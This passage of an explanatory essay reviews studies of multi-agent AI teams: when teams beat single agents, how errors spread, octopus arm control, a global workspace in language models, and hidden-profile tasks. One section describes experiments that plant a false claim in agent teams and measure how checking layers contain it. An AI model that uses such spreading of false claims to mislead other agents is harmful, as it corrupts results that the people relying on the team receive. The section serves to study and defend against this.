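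Centralised teams raised the success rate on the financial questions from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. Independent teams lowered it on the crafting tasks from 56.8 to 17 per cent. Hybrid teams did nearly as well as the others on finance and lost slightly less on crafting (39.1 per cent). The sixth set, Terminal-Bench, consists of command-line jobs such as configuring a network. Single agents completed 34.4 per cent of them, independent teams 35 per cent and centralised teams 27.8 per cent. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and the software set, so the score for any one model and architecture on those sets could be off by about 20 points either way.

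Traces of the work help explain the difference between finance and crafting. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team split the same task among three agents, but only the third did anything useful. The first researched the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and the second checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. Each crafting step also depends on the one before, so three agents can't work on it in parallel, whereas financial research divides naturally into subjects they can study at the same time.

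Difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference. Kim and colleagues give each set a complexity score between 0 and 1, and finance (0.407) and crafting (0.419) have almost equal scores. The score wouldn't be a fair predictor anyway, because it partly reflects how much the teams lost on each set.

Across all the results, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average, with a standard deviation of 37.5 per cent. Centralised teams succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time, decentralised teams 47.7 per cent and single agents 46.6 per cent. Averages like these depend mostly on which tasks the researchers chose, so a builder can't use them to decide whether to use a team.

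### Equal budgets

Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and developers usually pay by the token. Kim and colleagues report that they gave single agents and teams the same total budget of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per attempt on average, but their other figures don't fit this very well. A centralised team took 27.7 turns per task and a single agent took 7.2. The two succeeded about equally often, but the study's measure of success per thousand tokens is 67.7 for single agents and 21.5 for centralised teams, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. The teams also had a higher step limit. A single agent could take 10 steps, while three agents in a centralised team could take three steps each in up to five rounds, or 45 in total. Perhaps the budgets were equal only for reasoning, and the messages between agents used additional tokens.

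This matters most for the financial result. If a single agent could make three attempts at each question for the same money, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

$$1 - 0.651^3 = 0.72$$

which is higher than the centralised teams' 63 per cent. A real agent would do worse than this, because it tends to repeat its own mistakes and somebody would have to recognise the right answer. Still, some of the 80.8 per cent gain may have come from extra computation. The losses on crafting are harder to explain away, since the teams lost despite having more to spend.

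Kim and colleagues also review earlier comparisons that give similar grounds for caution. In one, Andries Smit and colleagues found that debate between agents did not reliably beat self-consistency, a method that asks one model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. In another, Mingyan Gao and colleagues found that teams' advantage shrank as the underlying models improved, and that the strongest models working alone often beat teams.

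### Where extra agents stop helping

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression equation to all 260 results. In that equation, the effect of a larger team depends on how well a single agent does:

$$\text{effect of adding agents} \propto 0.040 - 0.236\,p$$

Here $p$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero at $p = 0.17$, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of roughly 45 per cent. Extra agents tend to help below this rate and hinder above it.

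Some of this is because a team has less room to improve on a stronger single agent. If the agent already succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a team can gain at most 10 percentage points. At crafting, the single agent scored 56.8 per cent, so even a perfect team could have improved on it by only 76 per cent in relative terms, too little to match the gain in finance.

The crossing point could be well above or below 45 per cent, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The 260 results also come from only six sets of tasks, so they are not all separate evidence. Once Kim and colleagues allow for this, the term with the coefficient −0.236 is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). They still call the threshold effect their most robust finding, citing a different term that is significant (p = 0.004). But that term is the single agent's own success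 rate, and its positive coefficient means only that teams do better on tasks that single agents also find easier.

The 45 per cent rule did better in a more direct check on the software and Terminal-Bench sets, where it fitted 94 per cent of the 16 combinations of model and task set. But some averages did not fit the rule. Decentralised teams gained a little on office work, even though single agents already scored 62.9 per cent, and centralised teams did worse than single agents on Terminal-Bench, even though single agents scored only 34.4 per cent. A low score for a single agent seems to leave room for a team to help, but whether it does depends on whether the work can be divided.

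### A modest fit and good choices

The full equation has 20 parameters, covering factors such as the model's ability, the number of tools and the amount of communication. To test it, Kim and colleagues repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the results and predicted the remaining fifth. The cross-validated $R^2$ was 0.373, which means that the equation accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation in results it had not been fitted to. A much simpler version, with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination improved the predictions very little.

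Yet the equation identified the best architecture in 87 per cent of the held-out cases. Random choice would be right 20 per cent of the time, and an equation based on the model's ability alone was right 54 per cent of the time. The two results are compatible because choosing an architecture requires only ranking the options correctly. If the equation predicts 50 per cent for a centralised team and 40 per cent for a single agent, and the true figures are 80 and 70, it still picks the better architecture even though both predictions are 30 points too low.

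However, the 87 per cent applies to new combinations on the same six sets of tasks. Kim and colleagues had already fitted the equation to other models' results on those tasks, such as crafting, where every kind of team does badly. They acknowledge that success on an unfamiliar kind of task is much harder to predict. An engineer with a new kind of task would probably learn more from a small trial than from the equation.

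### What the error factors measure

The study also gives each architecture an "error amplification" factor. With a single agent set at 1, the factor is 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. The 17.2 cannot mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as single agents. If a single agent fails half the time, even a team that always fails has only twice that failure rate.

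Kim and colleagues define the ratio of failure rates separately:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{team's failure rate}}{\text{single agent's failure rate}}$$

On the overall averages, this ratio is $0.630/0.534 = 1.18$ for independent teams and $0.537/0.534 = 1.01$ for centralised ones. The larger factors, 17.2 and 4.4, estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the execution traces. This is a strange measure for independent agents, which never coordinate and for which the study records no coordination failures. The factor also had no significant relationship with success once the equation included the other measures (p = 0.658), so the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 is weak evidence that a centre makes a system more reliable.

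The study's classification of mistakes is more useful. Context omissions, in which an agent fails to use something already established, had a rate of 15.8 to 25.2 per cent in the baseline, 24.1 per cent in independent teams, 11.2 per cent in decentralised teams and 8.3 per cent in centralised ones. Logical contradictions followed the same pattern. Agents that question each other thus achieved much of the improvement without a centre. Hybrid teams could combine a centre with mutual questioning, but had far more coordination failures (12.4 per cent, against 1.8 per cent in centralised teams), perhaps because their rules were harder to follow.

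### What a checking centre can catch

Suppose four workers each write one section of a report, and an error in any section spoils the whole. If each worker is wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the share of spoiled reports is

$$1 - 0.9^4 = 0.34$$

Now add a centre that reads every section and corrects three errors in four. Each section is then wrong 2.5 per cent of the time, and the share of spoiled reports falls to

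$$1 - 0.975^4 = 0.10$$

A single agent that wrote all four sections with the same error rate would also spoil 34 per cent of reports, because all four sections have to be correct. The improvement comes from the checking, which another worker could do just as well as the centre if it could read the sections and send them back. The calculation also assumes that the centre never makes a correct section wrong.

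It assumes, too, that the centre is as likely to catch one error as another, which is doubtful when the centre and the workers are copies of one model. Suppose half the errors come from a misunderstanding that the centre shares, such as a mistaken rule about which leases count as debt. The centre never catches these, but it still catches three in four of the others. Each section is now wrong $5 + 1.25 = 6.25$ per cent of the time, and the share of spoiled reports is

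$$1 - 0.9375^4 = 0.23$$

Checking now saves about 12 reports in every 100, where it saved 25 before.

Workers can also share errors. In the extreme case, one misunderstanding affects all four sections of a report or none. Only 10 per cent of reports then contain errors, compared with 34 per cent when errors are independent, but the four sections of a bad report agree with each other, so comparing them does not reveal the error. If the centre has the same misunderstanding, it will approve all of these bad reports.

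Voting has the same weakness. If three agents answer the same question and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time when their errors are independent. If half of each agent's errors are common to all three, the figure is 5.8 per cent, and adding more such agents cannot bring it below 5 per cent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) examines a related design, a gate that lets an action through only after a second approval, and gives a bound on how well such designs suppress mistakes that allows for correlated errors. If two approvers each wrongly say yes 10 per cent of the time, the gate wrongly lets an action through 1 per cent of the time when their errors are independent and 10 per cent when they are identical.

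The share of one half is invented, and the experiments by Kim and colleagues don't provide a real figure. They measured how similar the agents' outputs were, but similar outputs can be right or wrong. They also tested 13 mixed teams on the web research tasks. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points less on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, while decentralised ones scored 2 points more. But all but one of the mixed teams paired a strong model with a weaker one from the same company, so they tested the effect of having weaker members rather than members with different blind spots. The exception combined a Google orchestrator with OpenAI workers and did worst of all, but one team is too little evidence to generalise from.

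In all three companies' families of models, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers scored 2 to 5 points higher than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. With 100 tasks per team, gaps of this size could be chance, but the agreement across the three families is some evidence that the workers' ability matters more. Even a capable orchestrator can't do much with poor search results.

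### Errors that begin at the centre

The orchestrator in a centralised team checks what the workers send, but the workers may have no way to check the orchestrator. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim in a team, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, and tracked which agents adopted it. They counted an agent as adopting the claim if its output repeated or relied on it, but not if the agent rejected it.

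One study tested whether agents would adopt a false claim in teams built with six widely used frameworks, with three or four agents in each team. In five of the frameworks every agent adopted the claim, and in the sixth 89 per cent did. Some of the teams included a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent, so giving an agent the job of checking did not reliably stop the error.

Two of the frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, are centralised. When Xie and colleagues planted the claim in the centre, it reached all the agents. When they planted it in a worker, it reached 15.9 per cent of agents in CrewAI and 9.7 per cent in LangGraph. They conclude that the LangGraph centre blocks errors from workers. That is plausible, but one agent in a team of four is 25 per cent of the team, so if the figures count agents at the end of each run, then in many runs even the worker that received the claim can't have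 repeated it. In LangGraph, a worker acts only when the centre calls on it, so some of the protection may have come from workers not being called.

#### The growth condition

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim by round $t$. In each round, an agent that has adopted it persuades each agent that reads its output with probability $\beta$, and an agent drops the claim with probability $\delta$. While few agents have adopted it, the probabilities for the whole team follow approximately

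$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \big[(1-\delta)I + \beta A\big]\,\mathbf{s}(t)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $A$ records who reads whom, with a 1 for each link and a 0 elsewhere. The claim spreads at first if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

Here $\rho(A)$, the spectral radius, is the size of the largest eigenvalue of $A$. It roughly measures how strongly the links let messages circulate and reinforce each other. It is $\sqrt{m}$ for a centre that exchanges messages with each of $m$ workers, and $n-1$ for $n$ agents that all read each other.

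In a LangGraph team with a centre and three workers, the fitted values were $\beta = 0.42$ and $\delta = 0.08$. Since $0.42 \times 1.73 = 0.73$ is far greater than 0.08, the condition holds, and the claim initially grows by a factor of $1 - 0.08 + 0.73 = 1.65$ per round. In an AutoGen team, where all four agents read everything, the values were 0.26 and 0.10, which give a factor of 1.68. So errors spread about equally fast in these two teams, but in the centralised team more depends on where the error starts.

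The condition is a poor guide to teams that work in a line, where each agent reads only the output of the one before. Messages never return to an earlier agent, so $\rho(A)$ is zero and the condition implies that the claim can't grow. Yet when Xie and colleagues sent a meaningless codeword along a chain of five agents, it reached 92 per cent coverage in one pass, as each agent relayed it with probability 0.92. The condition describes errors that build up through repeated exchanges, and Xie and colleagues treat it as a heuristic, not a calibrated measure of risk.

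#### Checking or relaying

To reduce $\beta$, Xie and colleagues added software that reads every message before delivery. It splits the message into single claims, checks each against claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradicted claims back to the agent that wrote them. Depending on the setting, it also looks up some or all of the uncertain ones. In the LangGraph team, the lightest setting reduced $\beta$ from 0.42 to 0.07, and the final share of agents that had adopted the claim fell from 80 to 18 per cent. The growth condition still held, but the claim grew by only about 12 per cent per round, and the work ended before it could spread far.

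In the main tests with planted claims, this layer kept the error out of the final result in 89 per cent of runs at its lightest setting and 94 per cent at its strictest. When agents reviewed their own messages instead, the figure was 32 per cent. This is consistent with models often missing their own mistakes, although the planted claims were also designed to sound credible. A version of the layer that could detect false claims but not block them kept the error out in only 3.1 per cent of runs, hardly better than the 2.2 per cent without any defence, so a checker needs the authority to stop a message as well as the knowledge to judge it. The strictest setting used 4.5 times as many tokens per usable result as self-review.

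Much of the difference between the two studies comes from the centre checking work in one and relaying it in the other. Kim and colleagues describe an orchestrator that compares the workers' reasoning before combining their results, and Xie and colleagues show how much less errors spread when something inspects the messages. The direction in which errors travel also matters. In the first study, the workers' errors reached a centre that could catch them, while an error planted in the centre moves down to agents that normally do what the centre tells them. The planted notice was also part of an agent's basic instructions, and a reviewer with no independent information about the data source had little reason to doubt it.

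The two studies also measure different things. An agent can repeat an outdated notice and still finish its task correctly, and a team can fail without any false claim spreading. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to plant the same checkable error in workers and in centres, with and without checking, and record whether the final answers were right.

### Between central and decentralised control

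Real systems can give the centre some decisions and leave the rest to other components. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 15 values of a parameter $d$, which ranges from 0 to 1, using the same model and the same five agents throughout. At 0, a central controller receives the whole request, plans the work, chooses workers and reviews their output. At 1, the agents decide among themselves whether to do the work, split it or pass it on.

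In between, a coordinator splits the request and sends each piece to either the central or the decentralised group. The probability that a piece goes to the decentralised group is

$$q = \begin{cases} 2d & \text{for } 0 < d \le 0.5 \text{ (small pieces)} \\ 2d - 1 & \text{for } 0.5 < d < 1 \text{ (larger pieces)} \end{cases}$$

This makes the dial easy to misread, because at 0.5 every piece goes to the decentralised group, while at 0.5001 nearly every piece goes to the central one. The agents also kept experience from practice questions. In most tests these questions came from BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, but in one test on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, they came from MMLU-Pro itself.

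| Questions | Central ($d=0$) | Best setting in between | $q$ at that setting | Decentralised ($d=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 21.7% | 88.7% | about 1 | 95.3% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 61.9% | 66.7% | 0.2 | 48.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on BBH | 66.2% | 85.6% | 1 | 84.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on MMLU-Pro | 70.5% | 84.8% | 0.5 or about 0 | 64.3% |
| RBench-T (graduate-level problems) | 55.8% | 73.0% | about 0 | 55.4% |
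| SMFR (another reasoning set) | 24.3% | 41.1% | about 0 | 4.2% |

An intermediate setting beat both extremes in five of the six cases, but the column for $q$ suggests that a mixture of central and decentralised control is not generally best. The best setting for RBench-T and for SMFR sends almost everything to the central group, and the best for MMLU-Pro after practice on BBH sends everything to the decentralised one. A mixture was clearly better only on AIME, by less than 5 points.

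A more likely explanation is that splitting the question helps. On BBH, the central group scored 21.7 per cent when it received whole requests and 75 per cent when it received almost all of them in small pieces. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of splitting from other changes, such as how the coordinator assembles the final answer. Splitting probably also uses more computation. Luck may also play a part, because there were 13 intermediate settings and only two extremes, each tested only two or three times, so an intermediate one was more likely to score highest by chance.

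Some of the differences are far too large to be due to chance, though. Fully decentralised control was excellent on BBH and almost useless on SMFR. The agents had practised on BBH, which may have helped, but practice on MMLU-Pro was associated with a lower decentralised score there. Peng and colleagues also found that results varied more from run to run when the pieces were larger, perhaps because a larger piece leaves its recipient more choices.

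All of these tasks involve answering questions, with no outside environment to explore. The study also has no single-agent baseline, so it doesn't show whether any of the 15 settings would beat one agent working alone.

### Stronger models and larger teams

Kim and colleagues checked their equation against three models that were newer than the nine in the main study, using the web research tasks:

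| Model | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 48% | 35% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% | 40% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% | 36% | 40% |

The equation predicted that the hybrid architecture would score highest, at 56 per cent, for all three models. This choice was wrong each time, so the equation's 87 per cent success rate in choosing architectures did not carry over even to slightly stronger models on a familiar set of tasks. The threshold was a better guide, as GPT-5.2 already scored 45 per cent alone and gained only 3 points from the best team, while the two Gemini models started lower and gained 14 each.

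If the threshold holds, better models will need teams for fewer of today's tasks. But people also give better models harder work, and a single agent may again succeed at that work less than 45 per cent of the time. Because the threshold is a success rate rather than a level of ability, progress alone doesn't make teams obsolete. This fits the earlier argument that assemblies of parts always do the hardest work of the day, and single systems catch up later.

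Stronger models could change the other results in either direction. A better orchestrator might divide the crafting task sensibly, or recognise that one agent should do all of it. Workers with better judgement might question an outdated notice, which would lower $\beta$ and raise $\delta$. But copies of a very capable model could make fewer errors and share a larger proportion of them, because the easily caught mistakes would disappear first. Having another copy check the work would then become less useful, while people came to trust the system more.

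The experiments cover only small teams. Kim and colleagues went up to nine agents with two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and the centralised version of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. From the average number of turns in their main experiments, they fitted the curve

$$\text{turns} = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

where $n$ is the number of agents. It predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with the 7.2 that a single agent took. A fixed budget would soon leave each agent with very little to think with. But the formula comes mostly from teams of three or four, and a large organisation would not normally have all its members in one conversation, so it can't tell us much about an automated firm with a million copies of one AI.

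Most of the teams also differed from a patchwork of specialists, because their agents shared one underlying model and differed only in their roles. Kim and colleagues kept the instructions identical across models to make the comparison fair, and did no extra training. A developer who trained models to work together, or adjusted the instructions for each architecture, might get different results with the same links between agents.

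## Experiments on whether parts can use what the centre knows

A team of well-connected agents can still fail because they don't share information or because the agent that receives it doesn't change what it does. Final scores don't distinguish between these two failures. Biologists have partly separated them by studying how an octopus's brain and arms share information. AI researchers have looked for the same kind of sharing inside a single language model and in groups of agents that each hold part of the evidence.

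### An arm cut off from the brain

Only about a third of an octopus's neurons are in its central nervous system (Zullo, Gutnick and colleagues, 2020, *Octopus Vulgaris Uses Proprioceptive and Tactile Information to Direct The Movement*). The rest are in the peripheral nervous system, which includes eight arms full of sensors. Early researchers therefore doubted that the brain learned much from the arms beyond what the eyes could see.

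An octopus normally reaches for something by pushing a bend along its arm towards the tip. *Control of octopus arm extension by a peripheral motor program* (Sumbre, Gutfreund and colleagues, 2001) reports that electrical or mechanical stimulation made arms whose connection with the brain had been cut extend almost exactly as they would in a living animal. *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion* explains that a short train of electrical pulses to the nerve cord of an amputated arm is enough to start this movement. The arm can bend in a practically unlimited number of ways, but the brain may need to set only three or four quantities to control a reach. Two give the direction of the arm's base, one drives the bend forward, and another may control how far the arm stretches.

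*Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* lists movements besides reaching that researchers have produced in severed arms, including gripping with the suckers, probing, and recoiling from something unpleasant. The review compares the arm's nerve cord with the human spinal cord, whose circuits can run reflexes and rhythmic movements such as walking with little help from the brain.

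Sumbre and colleagues tested whether an arm needs downward access while it carries out a standard movement, and found that it doesn't. But the experimenters' pulse replaced the decision to reach, so the arm never had to choose a target. The experiment also doesn't show whether the brain could guide an arm when the task requires it.

There was some reason to think that an octopus's arm couldn't use what its brain knows. When researchers stimulated the highest motor centres of the brain, several arms made the same movement, and no stimulation moved just one arm. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* takes this as evidence that the brain has no point-by-point map of the body and sends general commands to many arms at once.

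### Mazes for one arm

*Octopus vulgaris uses visual information to determine the location of its arm* (2011) directly tested whether an arm can use information from the brain. The octopus had to put a single arm into a maze with three compartments and reach the one with a visual mark. Signals from the eyes go to the brain, so the arm could reliably find the right compartment only if the brain influenced where it went. The octopuses succeeded, but the experiment did not show whether the brain also used sensations from the arm or relied only on seeing it move.

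In *Use of Peripheral Sensory Information for Central Nervous Control of Arm Movement*, Gutnick, Zullo and colleagues (2020) tested whether an octopus's brain can use information from its arms. They built two kinds of two-choice maze. In one, the octopus had to use information about how its arm was moving, and in the other, what the arm touched. The animals learned both. They made slower, searching movements in the touch maze, as one would expect if they needed to feel the surface before choosing.

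The octopuses could then solve the mazes with arms they hadn't used before, according to *Do octopuses' arms have a mind of their own?*, an account from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology. If each arm had learned separately, an untrained arm would have chosen correctly only about half the time. So what one arm felt must have reached the brain, and the brain must have used it to guide another arm.

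The researchers describe this as the brain making information available to each arm, which may slightly overstate the result. The brain could have sent the new arm a simple order, such as "go left", without the reason for it. As in the coin example, a very short message from a centre can be enough for a component to act correctly. So the maze experiments show that the brain's knowledge can change what an arm does, but not whether the arm's own neurons can obtain that knowledge and use it in local decisions. Gutnick and colleagues conclude that the arms are highly capable of acting independently but are also under considerable central control. That makes the octopus a poor model for a network with no centre, though people often use it as one.

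### A workspace in the brain

Global workspace theory explains how information from one part of a brain could become available to all the others. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version based on neurons. As *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory, specialised processes for vision, language, movement and so on work in parallel, mostly without access to each other's results. They compete for a shared workspace with very little room, and whatever gets in becomes available to all of them. In this theory, being conscious of something means having it available in this way.

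The competition is supposed to be close to all-or-nothing. A faint image either fades after some local activity or triggers a sudden burst of activity across much of the brain about a quarter of a second after it appears, which Dehaene and Naccache call ignition. The lack of room would explain why people concentrating on one thing can fail to notice somebody walking past in a gorilla suit.

The workspace is more like the blackboard in Hearsay-II than an orchestrator, because it doesn't need a component that gives orders. It gives every process downward access, but only to the information selected for the workspace. A process whose information isn't selected may still use it locally, but the rest of the brain never receives it.

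The evidence in people is mixed. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of workspace theory and a rival, integrated information theory, in *Nature*, using predictions agreed with supporters of both. Volunteers looked at pictures while researchers recorded their brain activity. Frontal areas, which are important in Dehaene's version of workspace theory, carried information about some features of the pictures but not others. The burst of activity that workspace theory predicted when a picture disappeared was mostly missing. One of the main predictions of integrated information theory also failed.

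### A workspace in a language model

Researchers can replace one concept with another partway through a language model's calculation, which neuroscientists can't do in a person. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The parts in their experiments are layers and circuits of one network, which aren't components in the sense used for agents. But the question of whether information in one place is available elsewhere applies to both.

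For each token in a text, a model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for each possible next token. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the concepts that a vector in a middle layer makes the model ready to mention, even if it never does. They measured how a tiny change in the vector would affect the final vectors at that position and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 passages:

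$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying a vector by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual conversion gives a ranked list of tokens. Averaging over many passages removes effects peculiar to any one of them. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It gives each token its own direction in the space of vectors, and they call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

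In one demonstration, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but "nine" ranked high in the lens's list in the middle layers, followed by "seven" in later layers.

#### Replacing one concept

To test whether the model uses these concepts, Gurnee and colleagues swapped them. Let $V$ contain the directions for two tokens, such as "spider" and "ant", and let $c = V^{+}h$ be the amounts of each in the vector $h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The new vector is

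$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. If a vector contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it ends up with 1 and 5, and nothing else about it changes.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally continues with 8. After the swap, it continued with 6, although the prompt names neither animal. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, the swap produced the answer matching the new concept in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

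If information is broadcast, many parts of the model should be able to use it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China in the J-space while the model answered prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers all changed to match. Across 16 types of question, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. Most failures occurred where the original concept was already weak in the J-space, as with small numbers. The model may store small numbers in some other way, so the failures could come from the lens as well as from the model.

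The J-space accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's vectors, and the experimenters also checked whether the rest would work as well. For 90 questions, they used a different method to find the model's internal pattern for the hidden step, then split that pattern into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part changed it in 28 per cent, or 6 per cent when they stopped the change from re-entering the J-space.

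#### Information that stays local

The model also uses information that its workspace doesn't contain. When it continues a passage with lines of fixed width, it has to track the number of characters to break each line in the right place. Gurnee and colleagues found no sign of this count in the J-space during the task, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. But when they asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

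Sometimes a process doesn't use a concept that is in the workspace. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens's list whatever the task. After "Spanish" was swapped for "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but it went on writing fluent Spanish. The process that keeps the text in Spanish apparently doesn't use the workspace.

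Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, cut performance on questions with a hidden step to near zero. It hardly affected tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working. The written working seems to have partly replaced the workspace, because later steps could use it.

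The researchers also looked for the parts of the model that distribute the information, and found attention heads that were especially good at carrying J-space content. Attention heads copy information between positions in the text. When the researchers planted a concept in the model's vectors, the model reported it 54 per cent of the time. Disabling the top 1 per cent of them reduced this to 9 per cent, but disabling the same number of random heads didn't reduce it.

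#### What remains in dispute

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, accept in the *External commentary* that some of the model's representations are unusually accessible, but they are less sure that these form a single workspace. Concepts useful for arithmetic and those useful for stories might become accessible by separate routes and have little influence on each other. They also point out that the J-lens picks directions by their effect on later words, so it would tend to find influential ones anyway. That could explain some of the broad influence, but not why a swap changes the named author and leaves the grammar unchanged.

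Dehaene and Naccache call the result a landmark but list several differences from the brain. Information in a brain circulates in loops, while in a language model it passes through the layers once for each token. They also asked for evidence of ignition, and Gurnee and colleagues added an experiment that fed the model a blend of two country names. In early layers, the vector changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through, it jumped to one country or the other. The size of the workspace is harder to compare. About 25 directions are active at once, but many are near-synonyms, and when the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time.

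Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. He is convinced that models keep intermediate results in some kind of shared store, but he isn't convinced of all the details. He also expects the lens to miss concepts that don't correspond to a single token. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience.

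Nanda's explanation of why such a store would develop also suggests why it may be hard to reproduce between agents. Many circuits write a concept such as "basketball" and many others read it, so they all need to use the same direction for it. Training a single network adjusts the writers and readers together until they match. Separate agents have not been trained together in this way, and the format they share is ordinary language.

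### When each agent holds part of the answer

Psychologists have long used hidden-profile tasks to test whether groups pool what their members know. In these tasks, the facts everyone shares favour the wrong option, and the group can work out the right one only by combining facts that individual members hold.

Suppose three agents must choose between two suppliers that differ only in their number of advantages, all equally important:

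| Who knows about it | Advantages of supplier A | Advantages of supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents | 3 | 1 |
| Only agent 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only agent 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Only agent 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 4 |

Each agent can see three advantages for A and two for B, so all three recommend A, although B is better. A vote would choose A, and an orchestrator that collects only recommendations would have no reason to suspect a problem. If agent 1 mentions its private fact, the other two see a tie. The agents have to share all three private facts before they can all see that B is better.

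They may easily not come up, even if nobody reasons badly. Say each agent mentions any given fact that it knows with probability 0.4. A fact that all three know comes up with probability

$$1 - 0.6^3 = 0.78$$

Each private fact comes up with probability 0.4, so all three come up with probability $0.4^3 \approx 0.06$. The group therefore spends most of its time on what everybody already knows. If the agents mentioned each fact with probability 0.9, the chance of hearing all three private facts would rise to 0.73.

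People do show this pattern. *Consilience* (2026), a study of communication between agents, cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups discussed information all members had far more than information only some had. Groups were also significantly less likely to find the right answer when the facts were divided among members than when everybody had all of them.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) describes HiddenBench, which runs the same kind of test on language models using 65 tasks in areas such as healthcare and organisational planning. Five of the tasks come from published experiments in which people had reliably failed to pool their knowledge, and these keep the original division of shared and private facts. Every agent receives the shared facts and a private clue,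 and the group discusses the options before it decides.

*Consilience* reports tests of 15 models from four families, in which groups that had enough information between them still settled on wrong answers. Larger models and models that reasoned better weren't reliably better at pooling information. This is a reason to doubt that the problem will disappear as models improve, although a comparison of models from one period can't rule that out. Adding agents or rounds of discussion doesn't guarantee a better result either. In the supplier example, another agent with only the shared facts would add one more vote for A.

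The private clues in HiddenBench are short enough that a single agent could easily hold them all. The researchers kept them short to isolate failures of coordination from the difficulty of the task. With clues this short, the sensible solution would often be to give them all to one agent. The results matter more for systems that can't do this because the material is too long for one context or belongs to different owners.

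#### Sharing without combining

*Silo-Bench* (2026) reports 1,620 experiments on what happens after agents start to share information. Without instructions, the agents formed patterns of contact that suited the task and exchanged plenty of information, but they failed to combine what they had gathered. On the most complex tasks, the extra work of coordinating cancelled out everything the agents gained by working in parallel.

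Some groups developed a leader, and these groups did worse on complex tasks. *Silo-Bench* attributes this to information having to pass through one agent that couldn't process it all. But the leaders weren't assigned at random, so groups that were already struggling may have been more likely to turn to one. The result also may not apply to systems designed with a centre. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, centralised teams did about as well as decentralised ones on average.

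In the supplier example, the agents can share all three private facts and still fail to combine them. An agent has to notice that the facts are three different advantages, add them to the one everybody knew, and compare the total with A's. If it has already recommended A twice, those earlier messages in its context may pull it towards A again. The final agreement would then look like a considered decision in the logs.

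### Passing on internal states

Messages between models lose information, so some researchers have tried to connect the models directly, as Patel imagined for the copies in his automated firm.

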